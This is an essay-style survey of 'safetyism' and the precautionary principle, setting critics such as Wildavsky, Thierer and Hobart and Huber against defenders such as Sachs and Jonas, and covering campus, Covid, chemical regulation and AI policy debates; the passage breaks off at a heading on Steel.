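# Safetyism as a policy stance: when precaution is justified and when it does more harm than good

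## What critics mean by safetyism

Critics use "safetyism" to mean treating safety as a value that nobody may trade against anything else. They have applied the word to colleges that shield students from upsetting speakers, to pandemic lockdowns and, more recently, to people who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence. The charge is part of an older argument about how to handle risky or unfamiliar things before anyone knows how much harm they do. Supporters of precaution want to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, if the harm could be serious. Supporters of permissionless innovation want to allow new things by default and deal with harms as they appear. People who complain of safetyism usually lean towards permissionless innovation. Taken strictly, though, their complaint is about whether someone ever lets caution give way to other concerns, not about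 how cautious that person is.

### Where the word came from and where it went

The word spread through *The Coddling of the American Mind*, a 2018 book about overprotection in American universities by Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech lawyer, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist. *The Safety Police*, their magazine version of the argument, defines safetyism as a culture or belief system that makes safety a sacred value. People who hold this view refuse to make the trade-offs that other practical and moral concerns demand, "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger".

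The Coddling's acknowledgements credit Pamela Paresky, Lukianoff's chief research officer in the early stages of the project, with "coining the term" safetyism. The complaint is much older than the word. The humorist P. J. O'Rourke attacked "safety Nazis" in a 1982 article, which the Cato Institute has since reposted, and his targets included seatbelts and safety bumpers.

Lukianoff and Haidt worried about children whose parents and schools teach them to stay "emotionally safe". In their account, such children grow more fragile, adults respond by protecting them more, and the extra protection makes them more fragile still. They compared this to keeping small children away from peanuts, which turned out to be a main cause of peanut allergy. So in the original version of safetyism, the protective measure harms the person it is supposed to protect.

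In spring 2020 the word spread from debates about campuses to debates about Covid. Lukianoff first applied it to the pandemic in *Catching up with 'Coddling' part two*, published by FIRE, the free-speech group he runs. He feared that young people would hear that the crisis had damaged them for good, and would believe it. Others applied the word to the lockdowns themselves. In an essay for the website UnHerd that May, Matthew Crawford described a Californian city that cited the virus when it closed its trails to mountain bikers but not to hikers. He suspected that precautions ratchet up, because people tolerate the remaining risk less as they become safer, and officials seldom give up emergency powers. He offered no data for this, and the essay is as much about class and politics as about risk.

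In *Safetyism Isn't the Problem*, a 2020 opinion piece for The New York Times, Paresky, who coined "safetyism", pointed out that people and cultures differ in how much risk they will tolerate, and that everyone tolerates some. Someone who wanted to reopen more slowly than her neighbour usually just tolerated less risk. Paresky thought each side was judging the other by its most extreme members. She reserved the word for a narrower problem, a mentality that makes it hard to change course even when doing so might save lives. Authorities were still closing beaches and ordering people to wear masks outside at all times, despite growing evidence that the virus rarely spread outdoors. Their fault was failing to act on that evidence, since even a very cautious official who had taken it in would have sent people to the beach.

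Critics of institutions use the word differently. In Prospect's *Can bureaucracies ever protect you?* (2021), the economist Paul Collier describes how two social workers moved his frail parents into a care home one Friday, in case an emergency happened over a weekend with no visits. On the Tuesday his mother fell out of an unfamiliar high bed and broke her hip, and on the Wednesday she died. Collier defines safetyism as procedure taking the place of judgment, and thinks it protects only the bureaucracy. Michael Brendan Dougherty, in American Compass' *On the true nature, and danger, of safetyism*, likewise blames fear of lawsuits and complaints more than fear of danger. These serious accusations describe people who readily trade someone else's safety for their own protection from blame, which is close to the opposite of holding safety sacred.

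By 2023, critics were also applying the word to AI. Hobart and Huber's *Against Safetyism* (2023) used it against those who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The essay's opening, excerpted by RealClearBooks, dismissed the best-known doomsday scenarios as resting on questionable assumptions. An editor's note to the essay called concern about AI generally justified but safetyism perhaps the greater danger. Hobart and Huber's 2024 book *Boom*, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), said that "AI safetyism" could itself become an existential risk by holding back progress. Critics still apply the word to campuses too. Gujon (2026), in *Safetyism has made society terrified of disagreement*, complains of universities that teach students to avoid intellectual conflict.

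When critics extended the term "safetyism" from campus life to pandemics and AI, they kept the tone but lost much of the original argument. On campus, they could call the risks "trivial", since a distressing lecture is a small harm. A pandemic or human extinction is not trivial, so critics who apply the term to AI have to argue that catastrophe is unlikely, which is the point the two sides disagree about. The harm done by too much precaution also falls on different people. Overprotection harms the students it is meant to protect, whereas slowing a technology mostly harms other people, who would have benefited from it and may never find out.

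### How it differs from ordinary caution

Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote a definition by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors, in which a sacred value is one that a community treats as having "infinite and transcendental significance". The word "infinite" matters, as a comparison with ordinary risk aversion shows. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* reviews expected utility, the theory that economists normally use for choices with known odds. To calculate expected utility, you score each outcome by how much the person values it, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Suppose someone values a sum of money at its square root, so that each extra pound matters less to her. A certain £50 scores about 7.1. A coin toss for £100 or nothing scores half of 10, which is 5, so she turns it down although it also pays £50 on average.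 She is risk-averse in the ordinary sense, but a large enough prize outweighs her caution, and she takes the toss if the prize is above £200.

A sacred value, which psychologists also call a protected value, is one that people refuse to trade off against anything else. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe two practical problems with such values. If one person in a survey puts an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If two people hold conflicting absolute values, no decision can satisfy both.

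Safety engineering uses wide margins, which can look obsessive from outside, but it also limits them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) that builders commonly make bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect, and that food regulators traditionally set the highest permitted dose of a substance at a hundredth of the dose that did laboratory animals no visible harm. The margins are wide partly because they have to cover accidents that nobody has thought of. British law also favours safety heavily but still considers what it takes to achieve. Under the 1949 court judgment set out in *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a measure out only if the sacrifice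 is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE adds that the courts have never said exactly what counts as grossly disproportionate.

Precaution is different again, because it concerns how much proof to wait for. Suppose the first tests of a new chemical are worrying but inconclusive. Hansson argues that a textbook should leave the result out, but that a regulator may still have good reason to act on it. This doesn't require the regulator to ignore the drawbacks of acting. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that tell decision-makers to act against possible serious harm without waiting for proof, and some strong wordings of it come close to requiring regulators to ignore those drawbacks.

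### Three signs, and two cases to try them on

If safetyism means refusing to trade, it should leave marks that a critic and a defender can both look for:

1. No benefit, however large, would change the verdict.
2. The probability and the size of the harm play no part in it.
3. Nobody counts what the safety measure itself costs.

The signs have some basis in research. *Protected Values* (1997), by Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, reports five studies in which people who refused trade-offs also tended to ignore quantity and to deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade-off was necessary.

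People's declared positions, however, are a poor guide to what they will do. Baron and Leshner asked 49 online volunteers to imagine themselves as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, and varied the benefits, the harms and the odds of each. Some volunteers took an absolute line, for instance that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm. Yet they approved it in 43 percent of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. At a one-in-ten chance of harm, that fell to under 8 percent. Where volunteers had taken no absolute line, the figures were 86 and 34 percent. The absolutists were much stricter, but they also considered the odds. Baron and Leshner call this "strong opinions, weakly held". The samples were small and the choices imaginary. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their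 Choices?* also found that, under one method of questioning, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than others.

This suggests applying the signs to rules and stated arguments rather than to people's characters. Slogans are weak evidence of safetyism. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, declared in 2020 that the state would not "put a dollar figure on human life", but by mid-May parts of the state were reopening.

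The US decision on Red No. 3, a food dye, shows all three signs. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission to use the dye in food and swallowed medicines "as a matter of law" (FDA, 2025). Two studies had found cancer in male rats given high doses, though the agency says the dye causes it through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats. FDA explains that the Delaney Clause of 1960 still bars it from authorizing any color additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Under that rule, no benefit could have changed the decision, which also did not consider the likelihood of cancer in people or the cost of reformulating medicines, which manufacturers have until January 2028 to do.

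Still, the ban may well be right. A dye's only benefit is color, so an official who weighed the benefits against the risks might have banned it too. Some flat rules also have a respectable defense, which Baron and Leshner trace to utilitarian philosophers: people who are bad at recognizing true exceptions do better to allow none. A defender of the Delaney Clause could say that Congress weighed the matter once, in 1960, so that officials would not have to argue over every additive. A rule that shows these signs cannot respond to the facts of a case, but it may still give the right answer.

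Grounding an airliner over a suspected engine fault is not safetyism, even if hundreds of passengers lose a day and the engine turns out to be sound. The danger may seem imaginary afterwards, but the airline made its decision by comparing a delay with a crash. It would have flown the plane if a mechanic had traced the warning to a broken sensor, and it might have flown with the warning light on if this had been the last flight out of a city under bombardment.

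### Two ways to be wrong

Grounding a sound aircraft is still a kind of mistake. It is a false positive, which means restricting something that would have been safe or worth its risks. A false negative means allowing something whose harm outweighs its benefit.

| | The activity is safe, or worth its risks | The activity does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict it | False positive: people lose the benefits | Correct: people avoid the harm |
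| Allow it | Correct: people get the benefits | False negative: people suffer the harm |

Scientists mostly guard against false positives because they do not want to report effects that do not exist. Hansson observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that checking an engine for defects reverses this priority, because missing a real defect is much worse than finding an imaginary one. In these terms, safetyism means counting only false negatives, which is no more reasonable than counting only false positives.

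People can weigh the two errors better when they know more about the odds. Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. Strictly, hardly any odds are known outside dice games. But an engineer with long records of how often a part fails can treat the failure rate as known, while an expert's estimate for a new type of part is little more than an informed guess.

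This matters for the second sign because a regulator who ignores good figures is at fault, but one who has none may simply be honest in declining to name a probability. The better question then is whether she changes her mind when evidence arrives, which is the question Paresky's beach example raises. Even when she doesn't know the odds, she should still account for the restriction's drawbacks, which are often easier to estimate than the danger.

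### Is it only an insult?

Nobody calls himself a safetyist. Wooden, in *A Call To Rhetorical Arms Against Safetyists*, regrets that hardly anyone calls other people safetyists either, and would like the word to shame its targets as "elitist" does. Since nobody identifies with the label, no group objects when people use it loosely. Peter Smagorinsky, a retired education professor, reported in 2026 that he had seen critics treat any attention to safety as an overreaction, and mock padded playgrounds and school crossing guards. He argues that these critics notice the worries of people they disagree with but overlook their own. His examples are schools that remove books with gay characters, and "patriotic" lessons that gloss over slavery to spare pupils unpleasant facts.

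Smagorinsky is surely right about how people use the word, but a word that nobody applies to himself can still describe something real, as "hypocrite" does. He also thinks that people need obstacles to develop, which is a good part of what Lukianoff and Haidt were saying. The charge of safetyism holds up when the critic identifies a particular rule or argument and shows that nothing could change it. It fails against someone who merely thinks a danger is more likely than the critic does, or minds it more. Accusing people who fear an AI catastrophe of safetyism is no substitute for arguing that the catastrophe is improbable.

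The same signs can also identify the opposite stance. Paresky called it "anti-safetyism" and described it as an obsession with freedom above all else, even the lives of people's grandparents. Someone who can't name any harm, at any probability, that would justify a restriction is also treating a value as sacred, in this case freedom.

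## The case against putting safety first

The best-known opponents of precaution don't treat freedom as sacred in that way. Mostly they argue about safety. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley who died in 1993, thought that people become safer by taking risks and learning from the results. Max More, a philosopher, and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who campaigns for the freedom to innovate, later turned similar ideas into rules for governing technology. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber's attack on AI safetyism relies on much the same reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

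1. Nobody can foresee a new technology's benefits, or most of its dangers.
2. Most harms show up early, while people can still correct them.
3. Wealth and technical progress are the main source of safety.
4. A rule against trying new things therefore removes more safety than it adds.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If harms usually appeared too late to correct, for instance, ignorance would be a reason to go slowly.

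### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience means being able to absorb a harm that nobody predicted, repair the damage and learn from it. A town worried about fire, for example, can ban the likely causes one by one, or it can pay for a fire brigade and save enough money to rebuild. The bans work only against causes the town predicted, whereas the brigade can put out a fire that started in a way nobody thought of and can also help in a flood.

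For anticipation to work, officials have to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. In the encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky call these demands "often impossibly" large. Resilience takes less foresight but a larger stock of general resources, such as money, energy, knowledge and competent organizations, which people can use whatever goes wrong. Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that capitalist societies build up the most of these resources because so many people there experiment independently.

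Wildavsky used the phrase "trial without error" for the demand that people know how a thing will turn out before they try it. In a passage that Thierer (2016) quotes at length in *Permissionless Innovation*, he points out that people held to this demand can never do anything. He also saw a less obvious problem. People find ways to reduce existing hazards by trying new things, so if trying becomes harder, they do less of it and those hazards go on doing harm.

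Wildavsky stuck to this view when events made it unpopular. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, asked whether it had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" and decided it had not. He thought risks were unlikely to have grown so fast in so many parts of life at once, so he looked for the cause of the new anxiety in people rather than in the world. That may explain why Americans had become more fearful, but it doesn't help anyone judge how safe a reactor is. He also replied that accidents are part of life, but this would be equally true after a much worse accident.

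### From an argument to a rule

More's *The Proactionary Principle* came out of a 2004 summit at the Extropy Institute, which promoted technology as a way to overcome human limits such as ageing. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. It requires decision-makers to count the opportunities lost to a restriction and to treat natural dangers as seriously as man-made ones. A 2005 version also requires them to set a trigger for reopening each decision once conditions may have changed. More believes that widespread use of the precautionary principle in the past would have left people without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This is plausible for versions of the precautionary principle that demand proof of harmlessness, but much less so for the 1992 Rio Declaration, which More also quotes and which calls only for cost-effective measures against serious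 or irreversible damage.

Thierer favors a simpler rule, permissionless innovation, which lets people try inventions without prior approval unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. He would rather leave other problems to education, social pressure, voluntary standards and the ordinary courts. He objects, for example, to how the Food and Drug Administration treated 23andMe's $99 home genetic test. In 2013 the agency ordered the company to stop marketing the test's health information, and it later allowed only a limited version.

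In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), Thierer admits that neither camp has an agreed definition of technological harm, so "deal with harms as they appear" can mean almost anything. He expects both to end up relying on "soft law", meaning industry codes, negotiated best practices and other arrangements short of binding regulation.

Hobart and Huber's warning about AI safetyism makes most sense given the third premise, that if technology makes people safe, holding it back is dangerous. In the passage from *Boom* that Cafe Hayek reproduced, they present AI as the latest case of a general habit. Their other examples include policies against nuclear energy, the backlash against fracking, and the complaint that space exploration takes money from more urgent problems on Earth.

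### Does richer mean safer?

The third premise has the most quantitative evidence. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that annual deaths in the United States fell from about 1,622 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003. Typhoid, which had killed 27 in every 100,000, had almost disappeared. "A little richer is a lot safer", they write, and richer people do eat better, see doctors more often and live in safer places. But cleaner city water also contributed greatly to the decline of typhoid, and providing it took public authority as well as money.

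If wealth saves lives, we would expect a regulation that makes people poorer to cause some deaths. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, Wildavsky therefore argued that a safety rule must, at a minimum, save more people than it kills.

To apply the test, economists need to know how much lost income causes one death. Lutter and Morrall (1999), in *The Cost-Per-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations*, put the figure at $15 million, using data on how risky habits change with income. Other early studies compared the death rates of richer and poorer people, but such comparisons can't separate the effect of income from other causes. Some people are poor because illness stops them from working, and education may make people both richer and healthier. In 1992, when the White House budget office held up a workplace rule on air contaminants because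 its cost might increase deaths, Congress's auditors objected that nobody had shown that low income causes early death.

Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, tried to get round the problem with a formula from Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*. It needs two numbers:

- V is the value of a statistical life, or what a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, V is $10 million.
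- m is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend on their health.

A rule that costs people C dollars cuts their health spending by m × C. Suppose they have been spending up to the point where another V dollars would save one life. The cut then costs (m × C) / V lives, which comes to exactly one when

C = V / m

If V is $10 million and m is 10 cents in the dollar, $100 million of regulatory costs causes one death. Broughel and Viscusi's own inputs gave a range of $75.4 million to $123.2 million in 2015 dollars. Their 2021 paper, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, raised the range to between $83.1 million and $133.8 million for 2019.

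Nobody observed these deaths. They come from a formula that assumes people's health spending extends their lives about as much as they think it does, and the direct evidence on income and death is mixed. Broughel and Viscusi cite a study of Swedish lottery winners in which Cesarini and colleagues found no effect of wealth on adult deaths, and another in which Evans and Topoleski found that deaths in US counties fell by 2 percent four or more years after a Native American casino opened there. Broughel and Viscusi suspect that the studies that found no effect mostly follow adults for only a few years, and so miss the damage that poverty does in childhood. They may well be right, but this would only show that the effect exists, not whether it takes $100 million or $500 million to cause one death.

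Even if the estimate is right, few rules that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test would fail Wildavsky's test. People spend only a fraction, m, of each extra dollar on health, so V / m is always larger than V. A rule that costs more than V / m for each life it saves therefore also fails a cost-benefit test that values each life at V, unless it has other large benefits. The better method also made Wildavsky's test easier to pass, since the earlier comparisons had produced thresholds of only $8 million to $26 million in 2015 dollars.

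The results for individual regulations are mixed. Kuchler and colleagues, whose work Broughel and Viscusi summarize, studied a proposed ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico. Using one of the low thresholds, they estimated that the ban would prevent about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning but cause 8 to 12 through fishermen's lost income. Hahn and colleagues examined 24 federal regulations and judged that most of them caused more deaths than they prevented, although the 24 together saved lives. Nine recent air pollution rules passed Broughel and Viscusi's own test on the central estimates, though the two economists thought those estimates might be too generous.

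The test is still useful for answering anyone who refuses to put a price on life, because it compares lives saved with lives lost. Wildavsky's claim also covered more than lost income. If a rule stops someone from developing a vaccine, the money is a small part of the loss, and no estimate of this kind includes the people the vaccine would have saved.

### What planners cannot know

In September 2026, Thierer used the first premise against proposals to pause AI development or put it under government control. City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never gather the knowledge needed to run an economy. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek warned against the "pretence of knowledge", which Thierer explains as the belief that experts understand society well enough to direct everyone else's choices.

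Thierer sees the same conceit in the debate about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave consistently with human goals and values. He asks "Aligned with whose values?" and "Imposed by whose authority?" He argues that alignment is not an equation anyone can compute, and that people who treat it as one will end up with authoritarian schemes.

These are good questions for a world agency that wants to decide what every AI system should value, but they are much weaker objections to a rule that makes a company check whether its system will help a customer build a biological weapon. Officials can write that rule without a theory of human values, and a company that trains its own product to follow instructions is not planning anyone's economy.

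Hayek's point about knowledge doesn't transfer neatly either. The economist Acemoglu (2023) describes it as a point about scattered information on things like preferences, priorities and productivity. Buyers and sellers have this information because it concerns their own lives and work, and prices bring it together. But nobody has similar private information about whether a new kind of machine will fail catastrophically, and its price may never reflect harm to outsiders. (Acemoglu also suggests that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument altogether.) Thierer could reply that many competing companies will find more faults than one agency would. They probably will, but this only helps if they find them in time.

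### Ignorance on both sides

If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, developers have as little basis for confidently launching it as regulators have for confidently banning it. The case for launching therefore depends heavily on the second premise, that harms show up early and people can correct them.

Often they do, but one pattern should worry Wildavsky's followers. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, says that the benefits of innovation, unlike its harms, tend to be "anticipated, concrete, immediate, and privately allocable". Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and chemists did not warn until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments then phased them out, so one could count this as a success for resilience, but the harm had taken four decades to come to light.

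prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, offers the best answer to this problem. The writer, a chartered engineer, worries about a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions and the restrictions then preserve the uncertainty. The proposed way out is an observatory that collects data, incident reports and near misses, and has a direct line to officials who can quickly restrict a particular use. Such a body might have caught the ozone problem sooner. It would be of little use against a harm that gives no warning or spreads faster than officials can act.

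The long record of progress is not fully reassuring either. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* accepts that the benefits have far outweighed the harms so far, but suggests that good governance may deserve some of the credit and that the most important risks may not have appeared yet. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, thinks that deeper understanding gives people ever more power to damage the world as well as improve it. If he is right, the third premise could fail in the next century even if it has held for the past two.

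Hobart and Huber's warning about AI safetyism has a different problem, because it is itself a worst-case forecast, which critics of safetyism are supposed to distrust. Their argument is stronger when they challenge particular assumptions. In the essay that RealClearBooks excerpted, they question the claims that AI can't be contained and that nobody can build safety measures into it. Those are questions of fact, and a general preference for trial and error can't settle them.

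### What they would still restrict

None of these writers would let people try everything. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) say that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, we would need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". More gives priority to irreversible harms over temporary ones, although he considers restrictions only where a harm is both severe and significantly probable.

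Thierer gives the fullest list of conditions for precaution. He says it might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally doesn't when the harm is improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. He also objects far less to precautions that families and companies choose for themselves than to those that governments impose on everyone. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, published by the R Street Institute, he rejects a worldwide AI regulator but accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses.

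Some people who favor putting safety first have moved towards Thierer's position. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) writes that there is plenty to criticize in AI safety ideas. On Thierer's recommendation, she picked up Virginia Postrel's 1998 book, which contrasts "dynamism" with "stasis", and found that it helped her understand the dispute.

How much disagreement remains depends on how strictly one reads Thierer's list. If a harm must meet all five conditions, the exception adds almost nothing, because almost everyone already agrees on preventing a catastrophe that is probable and imminent. The hard cases are catastrophes that look unlikely or whose likelihood is unknown. The first premise, that nobody can foresee most of a new technology's dangers, makes the problem worse, because regulators may step in only after showing that a danger is highly probable.

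Thierer himself doesn't always read the list so strictly. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* reports him as accepting precautions where the consequences could be "irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic", with no mention of high probability. Elsewhere in his book he writes "or" instead of "and", which would justify far more precautions. His example of a sensible restriction, the control of uranium, also fits the looser reading. Governments restrict uranium because one person might cause a catastrophe with it, even though most people who wanted it probably never would.

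## The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution want officials to treat chemicals, pollutants and new foods as they already treat uranium, and to act before anyone has proved harm. They appeal to the precautionary principle, but Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counts at least twenty definitions of it and says they are incompatible.

### Three wordings

The most politically cautious wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still refuse to act for other reasons, such as that the measure costs too much or the damage isn't serious.

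In 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, and called for much stronger precaution. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting, and the group's statement appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement covers any activity that threatens health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious. It calls for precautionary measures even if some causal links remain unproven, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The organizers wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

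Two years later, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) was an attempt to turn the idea into working guidelines, partly to stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism. Under the guidelines, decision-makers should start with the fullest possible scientific evaluation. They may act if it gives them reasonable grounds to fear more harm than the European Union has chosen to tolerate, even if only a credible minority of scientists shares that fear. The communication cites a 1998 court ruling on the EU's ban on British beef exports during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, which held that the institutions could protect people without waiting for the risks to "become fully apparent".

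| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | Brussels, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers action | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Possible harm beyond the level the EU has chosen to tolerate |
| Evidence required | Less than full certainty | Some causal links may remain unproven | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation |
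| Action demanded | None in particular, but no delay on grounds of uncertainty alone | Precautionary measures, after a look at all the alternatives | A proportionate response, from a ban to a research program, or sometimes nothing |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity | On business where products need prior approval, otherwise case by case |

Scholars usually call the Rio wording weak and the Wingspread wording strong. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the law professor Sachs (2011) explains that weak versions permit governments to regulate under uncertainty, whereas strong ones make some regulation the default response to a serious threat. The company or person creating the risk then has to show that it is acceptable. Sachs defends a strong version but limits it to serious threats, because he doesn't want costly precautions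 against trivial dangers.

The weak version rules out treating missing proof as a reason to do nothing, though it doesn't tell anyone what to do next. Officials have often treated missing proof this way, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, which gives this as a reason to doubt the common criticism that everyone already believes the weak version. Sachs quotes a US senator, James Inhofe, who in 2004 argued against limits on carbon emissions partly because "the science of global warming is uncertain".

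### Who should have to prove what

Supporters of the strong version argue that proof of harm often arrives after the harm, that the people who profit from a risk seldom bear it, and that they usually know most about it or could most easily find out. If all this is true, it makes sense for the people who profit to show that an activity is safe enough, rather than for its possible victims to show that it isn't.

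Asbestos is the standard example of a harm that was proved late. By the time researchers had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The European Commission points out that some harms surface only ten or twenty years after people are exposed, and that such a risk can be reduced only at the time of exposure. A regulator who waits until the first people fall ill has therefore already let everyone else's exposure build up. She can't put off the decision in the meantime, because the substance is either on sale or it isn't. This shows that she may have to act on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't show who should supply the evidence.

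Many risks are also unfair, which strengthens the case for precaution. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), describes the typical case as one that trades a short-term gain, often for someone influential, against a harm that is uncertain or distant in space or time. Climate change is a good example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Simon Caney's argument that the benefits of business as usual go almost entirely to the affluent people taking the risk, while the damage falls especially on poor countries. The unfairness argument is weaker for medicines, because a patient who takes a new drug bears the risk but also gets much of the benefit, so a supporter of precaution has to rely on the other two claims.

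The argument Sachs stresses most is that precaution produces information about risks. His main example is the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when he wrote. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Companies were making or importing more than 73 billion pounds of chemicals a day, and basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of those in cookware, toys and beauty products. When the agency has to prove risk, a company has good reason not to test its chemicals, because a worrying result would only help the agency. If the company must show safety before it can sell, it has to do the research.

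Most supporters of putting the burden of proof on companies don't ask them to prove that a product is perfectly harmless, which nobody can do. Sachs would let legislators choose the standard, which might require a company to show "no substantial risk" or just that the benefits outweigh the risks. He notes that the United States already reviews new drugs in this way. The EU does the same for medicines, pesticides and food additives, although EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* says that for most other products consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. Some writers would split the burden, so that people who want a restriction provide some evidence of serious harm and the company provides the information needed for approval.

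A company required to test its own product still has an interest in good results, so somebody independent needs to check the work. Sachs doesn't want the rule applied everywhere. He thinks lawsuits and informed consent often work well enough when a risk affects only a few people.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, made a moral argument for precaution before any of these texts existed. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that when a technology might threaten humanity as a whole, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. Long-range forecasts are unreliable in both directions, so we can't expect to learn which is right before we have to act. Extinction would also be a worse loss than a missed improvement, which humanity can live without. Jonas thought that people may gamble with what is theirs,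 but that nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence to make life better.

He also defended people whose warnings don't come true. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, in a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, and he thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. He has a point, but it makes alarmists hard to check, because when a disaster doesn't happen, we can't know from that alone whether the warning worked or was wrong.

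John Harris and Søren Holm object that anyone who systematically discounts good news will form distorted beliefs, and may do more harm than good. The best reply is to treat Jonas's rule as a guide to which risks to take, not to what to believe. Hansson separates belief from action in the same way when he keeps a doubtful result out of the textbook but lets a regulator act on it.

A harder problem is that people can also forecast frightening results from restrictions. Hobart and Huber, for example, predict disaster if people hold AI back. Jonas's preference for the bad forecast doesn't help us choose when there is a bad forecast both for allowing a technology and for restricting it.

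### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, based the best-known objection to the strong principle on this difficulty. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he takes the principle to require regulation of any risk to people or the environment that has some minimal scientific plausibility, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation.

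But regulation also creates risks of this kind. It can keep people from something that would have saved them, as when slow approval delays a good drug. It can push them towards a substitute with its own dangers, which was a worry when the EPA tried to ban asbestos. It also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. So the principle forbids the regulation it demands, along with doing nothing and every compromise in between. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects it because "it leads in no direction at all", not because it leads in bad ones.

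His example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how both choices could kill. The limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous such small amounts were. In the worst case, the old limit might cost over 100 lives a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six. On the lowest estimate then available, every $7 million of regulatory costs led to one death, so the new limit might itself kill

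200 / 7 ≈ 29 people a year.

The EPA also feared that the expense would lead some people to switch from local water systems to private wells, which have high levels of contamination.

The strong precautionary principle requires the new limit if a regulator considers only the worst case for the old one, but forbids it if the regulator considers only the worst case for the new one, which is 29 deaths to save six people. If the regulator considers both worst cases, the principle rules out both limits.

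Sunstein thinks people miss this because they see only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they assume nature is benign. Plane crashes come to mind more easily than heat waves, so they worry more about crashes. They also dwell on how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is, and they overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere.

The figure of 29 deaths is somewhat doubtful. Sunstein doesn't endorse it, and says only that reasonable people believe regulatory costs can cause deaths. Under Broughel and Viscusi's later formula, the same spending would cause two or three deaths, fewer than the six lives saved in the lowest estimate of the benefits. Better numbers might therefore have settled the matter, unless the wells turned out to be deadly. But the strong principle, as Sunstein defines it, gives a regulator no reason to prefer better numbers, because speculative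 risks trigger it just as well-established ones do.

### Steel's repair

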